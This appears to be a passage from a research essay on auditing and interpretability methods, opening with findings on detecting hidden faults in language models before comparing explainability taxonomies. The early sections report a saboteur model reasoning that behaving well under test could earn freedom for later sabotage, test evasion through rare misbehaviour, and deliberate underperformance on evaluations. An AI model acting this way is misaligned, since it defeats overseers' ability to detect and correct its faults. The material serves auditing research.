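These saboteurs had no training in concealment, though, and a model that recognises a test might behave well until it ends. In one conversation, a saboteur considered in its written reasoning whether it was being tested and noted that good behaviour could earn it more freedom for later sabotage. It then refused the improper request. Steering may remedy this problem in a way that queries can't. The Opus 4.6 system card describes audits in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested.

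A model could also evade a test by misbehaving very rarely. To check whether Mythos Preview could do this, Anthropic told it to take a harmless action 1% of the time. The model never took the action in 4,000 attempts when it had no source of randomness and no suggested method for producing it.

AuditBench doesn't refute Casper and colleagues, because it tests only part of what they ask for. Its internal tools read or steer activations, but none uses gradients to search for failures, trains the model further or examines training data. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which query access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests.

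The results support letting auditors at least prefill answers and sample raw text, which requires little from a developer and substantially improved detection on half the models. Providing a sparse autoencoder requires much more, and AuditBench gives little reason to expect it to help much without a better auditor.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Planted faults are probably easier to find inside a network than faults that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with an adapter, a small addition to the existing weights that can change each weight matrix in at most 64 independent directions. They acknowledge that such narrow training affects a small, readable part of the model, whereas a fault that develops over a long training process may be more spread out.

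*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* exploits this concentration. It subtracts the original weights from the altered ones and keeps only the strongest direction of the difference:

$$W_{\text{altered}} - W_{\text{original}} \approx \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top.$$

Here $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the output and input directions of the largest change, and $\sigma_1$ is its size. The method isolates planted behaviours, but it needs a version of the model from before the fault, which may not exist if the fault arose gradually.

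Cywiński and colleagues encountered this problem in an earlier draft, where they trained two kinds of model almost entirely on conversations related to the secret. This biased the activations towards the secret in general, so internal tools looked unrealistically good at finding the hidden word. They later added ten times as many unrelated conversations to prevent this.

In other ways, planted faults are harder to find than natural ones. Models are rarely trained specifically to deny their natural faults, and the reckless actions of Mythos Preview were visible in ordinary use. The scoring can also be too strict, because an auditor gets no credit for reporting a quirk that Llama had before anyone altered it, although a developer would want to know about it.

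These differences affect some tools more than others: document training makes text completion more effective, a concentrated change does the same for internal tools, and training against confession makes direct questions less effective. A ranking of tools on one type of planted fault may therefore not hold for another type, let alone for natural faults. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on several types. Developers have no complete list of a model's natural faults, so they can't count the ones their tools missed.

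## Are the five axes independent, and what do they leave out?

The five axes are not fully independent, because a method's place on one can help predict its place on another. In the table, for example, every method that works with queries alone leaves the architecture unchanged.

| Method | Feature resolution | Explanation subject | Overhead | Architectural change | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
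| Occlusion | Regions of a chosen size | One prediction | One forward pass per region | None | Queries |
| LIME | Superpixels or words | One prediction | Many forward passes | None | Queries |
| Kernel SHAP | Superpixels, words or table columns | One prediction | Many forward passes | None | Queries |
| Integrated gradients | Pixels or tokens | One prediction | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | None | Gradients |
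| CAM | Cells of the last feature maps | One prediction | One forward pass, after any retraining | A new ending, unless the network already has it | One architecture |
| Grad-CAM | Cells of a layer's feature maps | One prediction | One forward and one backward pass | None | Known layer types |
| LRP | Pixels or tokens | One prediction | One forward and one backward pass | None | Known layer types |
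| TCAV | Concepts the user chooses | A class | Example pictures for each concept, then one forward and one backward pass per photo | None | Activations and weights |
| Activation maximisation | A whole synthetic input | A class or a neuron | Many forward and backward passes per image | None | Gradients for a class, activations for a neuron |
| Influence functions | Whole training examples | The effect of training data | A gradient for each training example, plus work with the Hessian | None | Weights and training data |
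| Concept bottleneck models | Named concepts | One prediction | Concept labels and training, then almost nothing | A layer of concepts | One architecture |
| Sparse autoencoders with attribution graphs | Internal features | A mechanism | Training an auxiliary network and labelling its features, then one graph per prompt | None | Activations and weights |

### Entries that are hard to place

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) classifies 26 visualisations of model predictions. It follows Nickerson and colleagues' definition of a taxonomy, which requires every member to have exactly one value on each dimension. Several entries in the table don't meet this standard.

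CAM's entry for architectural change depends on the network, because AlexNet needs new final layers while a network that already ends in global average pooling needs no change. Other entries depend on settings, such as the layer chosen for Grad-CAM, which gives 49 cells with 7 by 7 feature maps and 196 with 14 by 14. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that the right entries for LRP and CAM depend on which variant is treated as standard.

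Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are in the same row of the classification, even though an autoencoder shows what a layer represents across many inputs and an attribution graph traces how the network produced one output.

The resolution axis combines the kind of unit an explanation uses with how small that unit is. Influence functions, for example, use whole training examples, which are not pixels, regions, concepts or internal features. Size also doesn't apply to every kind of unit. A pixel is smaller than a region, but the concept "striped" has no size, since it can apply to a zebra's ear or a whole herd. It would be more consistent to record the kind of unit first, and its size only where size makes sense.

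The subject axis has a similar fault. An influence score explains one prediction in terms of training examples, so listing its subject as "the effect of training data" largely repeats what the resolution column already records. The axis also has no place for some sensible questions, such as which training images produced the horse classifier's watermark detector. That question involves both "a neuron" and "the effect of training data", but the axis allows only one of them.

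A classification can handle such cases by letting a method have several values, as *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) does when it tags each method on four dimensions (intent, object, presentation and methodology). Tags suit this field better than exclusive categories, but readers may infer combinations that don't exist. Activation maximisation would have the tags "class" and "neuron" for its subject and "gradients" and "activations" for access, but the tags would not show that explaining a neuron requires more than the gradient with respect to the input.

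### How the axes constrain one another

Finer resolution increases the overhead of a query-only method. For occlusion with patches that don't overlap, halving the side of each patch roughly quadruples the number of forward passes. Gradient methods avoid this because one backward pass computes the gradient for every pixel.

A developer who needs only the most important spot can search for it using fewer altered photos. On an 8 by 8 grid, a full occlusion map requires 64 altered photos, one for each hidden cell. The developer could instead hide each quarter of the photo in turn, divide the quarter with the largest effect into four, and repeat, which reaches a single cell after 12 altered photos. But this can fail if the photo has two watermarks and either is enough for the label "horse".

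A method that requires an architectural change can't be strictly model-agnostic, because inserting a layer takes more than query access to the network. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), a survey of more than 50 surveys, accordingly classes all transparent and self-explaining models as model-specific. However, some model-specific methods, such as LRP, require no architectural change.

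Surrogate models leave the original model unchanged, though they may look like an exception. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) describe an IBM toolkit that includes a method for learning short yes-or-no rules from data. They suggest that a bank could train these rules on the outputs of its existing loan model, which it would only need to query. The bank would then have a readable model, but the rules would explain the original only as far as they reproduced its decisions.

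Explaining a neuron requires internal access, since networks with identical outputs can contain different neurons. The access a method needs can therefore depend on its subject. Occlusion needs only queries to explain a class score, but Zeiler and Fergus had to read activations when they used it to explain a feature map.

Explaining the effect of training data requires the data but not necessarily the weights, since a developer could in principle retrain the network repeatedly, leaving out one image at a time, and query each retrained network.

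Other patterns in the table come from the choice of methods. For example, its three query-only methods each explain a single prediction, but the concept measures of Feng and colleagues explain a class using only queries.

### Which combinations are empty?

Leaving out overhead, the four resolutions, five subjects, five levels of access and two options for architectural change (yes or no) make 200 combinations. At least 62 are impossible, because someone with only queries and input gradients can't change the architecture, explain a neuron or a mechanism, or give an explanation in terms of internal features. That leaves three resolutions and three subjects, or 9 of the 40 combinations, at each of the two lowest access levels.

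Other combinations are possible in principle but unaffordable. Exact Shapley values for single pixels need only queries, but they would take $2^{50{,}176}$ of them.

Some gaps in the table are simply unfilled. To find the training images behind a watermark detector, a developer could replace the test loss in the influence formula with the neuron's activation $a(x)$:

$$-\nabla_\theta a(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat{\theta}).$$

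This estimates how fast the activation would change if training example $z$ were given slightly more weight. The mathematics allows this calculation, although none of the twelve methods does it in its usual form.

However, an empty place in a classification doesn't prove that no such method exists. None of the twelve methods combines pixel resolution with an architectural change, but B-cos networks do. The classification in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) also has empty places. It divides methods into passive ones, which explain a trained network as it is, and active ones, which change its architecture or training. It also distinguishes four types of explanation (rules, the meaning of hidden neurons, attributions and examples) and three scopes (one input, a group of similar inputs and all inputs). The survey's table lists no method for ten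 of the 24 possible combinations.

Two of the ten gaps come from how the survey classifies methods. One is passive explanation of a hidden neuron on a single input. Zhang and colleagues note that many attribution methods could easily do this, and Zeiler and Fergus had already done it in 2013. The other is active explanation of a single input by examples. ProtoPNet does this when it compares parts of a new photo with training images, but Zhang and colleagues list it only as global, while Schwalbe and Finzel treat it as local.

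Arya and colleagues put a question mark in their scheme wherever their toolkit lacks a method, even if one exists elsewhere. For instance, none of the toolkit's eight algorithms visualises a network's layers, although the paper cites methods that do.

### Other schemes

Zhang and colleagues' distinction between passive and active methods is broader than the architectural-change axis, and more useful because it also captures methods that change only the training. Tree regularisation, one of their active methods, trains a network so that a small decision tree can imitate it. During training, a program fits a tree to the network's predictions and measures the average number of steps from the tree's root to an answer. Since this number has no usable gradient, a second network learns to predict it from the first network's weights, and training penalises a high prediction. The layers don't change,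 so the method would be classed as "none" on the architectural-change axis. But the weights differ from those of an ordinarily trained network, so someone debugging an existing network would end up explaining a different one, as they would after adding a layer.

Zhang and colleagues also rank the types of explanation by how explicit they are, with rules first and examples last. Rules have no obvious place on the resolution axis, and they are hard to extract from large networks. With 20 yes-or-no features, a rule can include each feature as present, include it as absent or omit it, which gives $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible conditions. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a single decision tree can faithfully imitate a modern deep network.

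Arya and colleagues arrange their scheme as a decision tree. It divides explanations by whether they are static or interactive, concern data or a model, and are local or global. Further branches separate readable models from post-hoc methods and explanations by features from those by examples. The tree is easy to follow, but it places LIME and SHAP alongside gradient-based saliency maps, which need more access to the model. The toolkit's software does separate black-box from white-box methods.

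Schwalbe and Finzel organise their taxonomy by the steps of building an explanation system: defining the problem, choosing the properties of the method, and measuring the result. The taxonomy includes counterparts of all five axes among dozens of other properties. This makes it more useful as a checklist than as an overview, because few people could compare twelve methods on so many properties at once.

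Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four ways of building a taxonomy. Some papers sort methods by how they work, some by the kind of result they produce and some by several separate dimensions, while others mix these approaches. Papers can therefore classify the same method very differently. One classes TCAV as a concept model and another as a meta-explanation, a term for methods that combine other explanations.

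Two of the papers also give opposite classifications to integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that resembles LRP but compares the input with a reference. One paper classifies only DeepLIFT as based on altering the input, and the other classifies only integrated gradients that way. The disagreement is understandable because integrated gradients computes gradients on a series of altered inputs.

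Speith proposes three remedies. The first is a combined taxonomy that extends the usual dimensions with how a method works and what it produces, and allows several values on some dimensions. LIME could then be classified as both a surrogate model and a measure of feature relevance. The second is a searchable database of classified methods, and the third is a set of decision trees for different users and fields. The database seems the most useful, because readers could sort it by whichever property matters to them. Someone would still have to decide how to classify each method, and variants of LRP and CAM would need separate entries.

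| Scheme | Closest counterparts of the five axes | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Architectural change, and parts of resolution and subject | Not a dimension |
| Arya and colleagues | Subject, and parts of resolution and architectural change | Not a dimension |
| Schwalbe and Finzel | All five | Split between properties and metrics |
| Speith | Access, architectural change and part of subject | Not a dimension |

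### Søgaard's critique of ten taxonomies

Søgaard's *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* (2022, CEUR workshop proceedings, vol. 3318) criticises ten taxonomies on three grounds, including redundancy and incompleteness. A taxonomy is redundant if it makes the same distinction twice. For example, Carvalho and colleagues separate intrinsic from post-hoc methods and also "in-model" from "post-model" ones. A taxonomy is incomplete if some methods fit nowhere in it. Atanasova and colleagues recognise only methods based on gradients, altered inputs or simplification, which leaves out those that use attention weights.

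Søgaard calls taxonomies inconsistent when their categories overlap or change their meaning. Kotonya and Toni, for example, separate attention-based explanations from those in the form of rules, but a method that derives rules from attention weights belongs to both groups. Søgaard also criticises Zhang and colleagues for listing hidden neurons, which are part of a model, alongside rules and examples, which are forms of explanation. He found six methods that appear in more than one taxonomy, and the classifications conflict for four of them.

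All three criticisms partly apply to the five axes. A method that requires an architectural change can't be model-agnostic, and the resolution axis has no place for logic rules and mixes kind with size. Søgaard also objects that whether a method counts as model-specific changes as new kinds of model appear. This objection applies less to the five axes, because the five access levels mostly describe what a method reads, and a method that reads activations will still do so when architectures change.

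Søgaard proposes a taxonomy with only two dimensions. A method is global if it fits parameters to a sample of data, as when a probe learns to detect a concept, and local if it doesn't. A method is backward if it passes gradients or relevance scores back through the network, and forward otherwise. Integrated gradients and LRP are local and backward, while concept activation methods are global and forward.

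This is tidier, but some of his placements don't follow from his definitions. He classes influence functions and concept activation methods as forward, although influence functions use gradients of the loss and TCAV uses gradients of the class score. He also states that local backward methods always produce attributions to the input, but influence functions would be a counterexample if they were classed as backward, as his definition implies.

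LIME is also hard to reconcile with Søgaard's claim that only global methods can be unfaithful. He argues that local methods read quantities off the network, so people can only misinterpret them. He classes LIME as local, but it fits a linear model to a sample of altered inputs, and that model can fit the network badly even close to the original input. Guided backpropagation fits no parameters, so it counts as faithful on his account, although randomising the network's weights hardly changes its heatmaps. Calling the problem a misinterpretation doesn't help a developer who has to decide whether to trust the heatmap.

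Søgaard also concludes that no two methods in different categories can be equivalent, which would save researchers from looking for such equivalences. This holds if equivalent methods must perform the same operations, but methods in different categories can still produce similar results. For example, CAM is a forward method and Grad-CAM a backward one, yet they give nearly the same map on networks that end in global average pooling.

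### Should there be more axes?

The distinction between local and global scope is the strongest candidate for a separate axis. Speith found it in many of the papers he reviewed. The subject axis only partly covers it. One prediction is local and a class is global, but neurons, mechanisms and training effects can each have either scope.

| Subject | On one input | Across many inputs |
|---|---|---|
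| Output | Occlusion | TCAV |
| Neuron | Occlusion while recording a feature map | Network dissection |
| Mechanism | Attribution graph | Circuit for a task in a weight-sparse transformer |
| Training data | Influence on one test example | Effect on overall accuracy |

All eight combinations of scope and subject have an example, so the two are separate questions. One objection is that scope has no sharp boundary. Zhang and colleagues count integrated gradients and LRP as semi-local because they explain an input relative to a reference point, while most others call them local. It may be simpler to state which inputs an explanation covers, such as one photo, all photos labelled "horse" or the whole dataset.

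Audience is a weaker candidate for an additional axis. Arya and colleagues describe a loan officer who wants to see similar past applicants, a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change, and an executive who wants an overview of the model. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) similarly lists the users each type of method suits. These needs are properties of people and tasks rather than of methods. A developer and an auditor can use the same heatmap, and a better display can make a method suit new users without changing what it computes. The scope and units of an explanation already capture much of the difference between the three users in the loan example.

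Speith suggests fidelity, or faithfulness, as a possible dimension because a wrong explanation matters more when the stakes are high. He expects model-specific methods to be more faithful because they use the model's internals. This is doubtful as a general rule, since guided backpropagation also uses internals but can ignore much of what the network has learned. Faithfulness also varies between networks. In tests by Samek and colleagues, LRP was more faithful on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, a difference that a single entry for LRP would hide.

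Design guarantees faithfulness in one case, when a readable model serves as its own explanation. Schwalbe and Finzel note that such a model has a fidelity of 100%. In a concept bottleneck model, though, this applies only to the step from concepts to prediction.

Stability is even less suitable as a single axis, because the word covers several properties. Schwalbe and Finzel use it for how much an explanation changes when the input changes, and "consistency" for how much it changes when the model changes. They also want an explanation to change when the model's output changes sharply, which can conflict with stability where the network behaves erratically. A program that drew the same heatmap for every photo would be perfectly stable but useless. LIME's random sampling causes a separate kind of instability, and fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate.

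### Design and measurement

Faithfulness and stability are better treated as measurements than as axes. Schwalbe and Finzel list such measures separately from a method's properties, and divide them into measures that need no people, measures that test people on simplified tasks, and measures that test the complete system in real use. The five axes mostly describe a method's design, but part of each must also be measured.

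| Axis | Fixed by the method and its settings | Measured on each network or task |
|---|---|---|
| Feature resolution | The number and kind of units | How precisely the units locate the evidence |
| Explanation subject | What the explanation refers to | How well a finding holds for other inputs |
| Overhead | The number of passes and the labels required | Running time, memory and reading time |
| Architectural change | Which layers change | The accuracy gained or lost |
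| Access | What the method reads | Whether the extra access improves the explanation |

The layer chosen for a Grad-CAM map fixes the number of cells in the map, but how closely each cell matches the part of the photo that affected it depends on the trained network.

Some methods also have mathematical guarantees by design, such as the completeness of integrated gradients. Completeness doesn't ensure that the baseline is sensible or that a person will read the scores correctly.

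*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cautions that a property observed on images may not hold for text, tables or biological sequences. It also treats faithfulness, stability, sanity checks and human usefulness as different quantities, so a good result on one doesn't replace a test of another.
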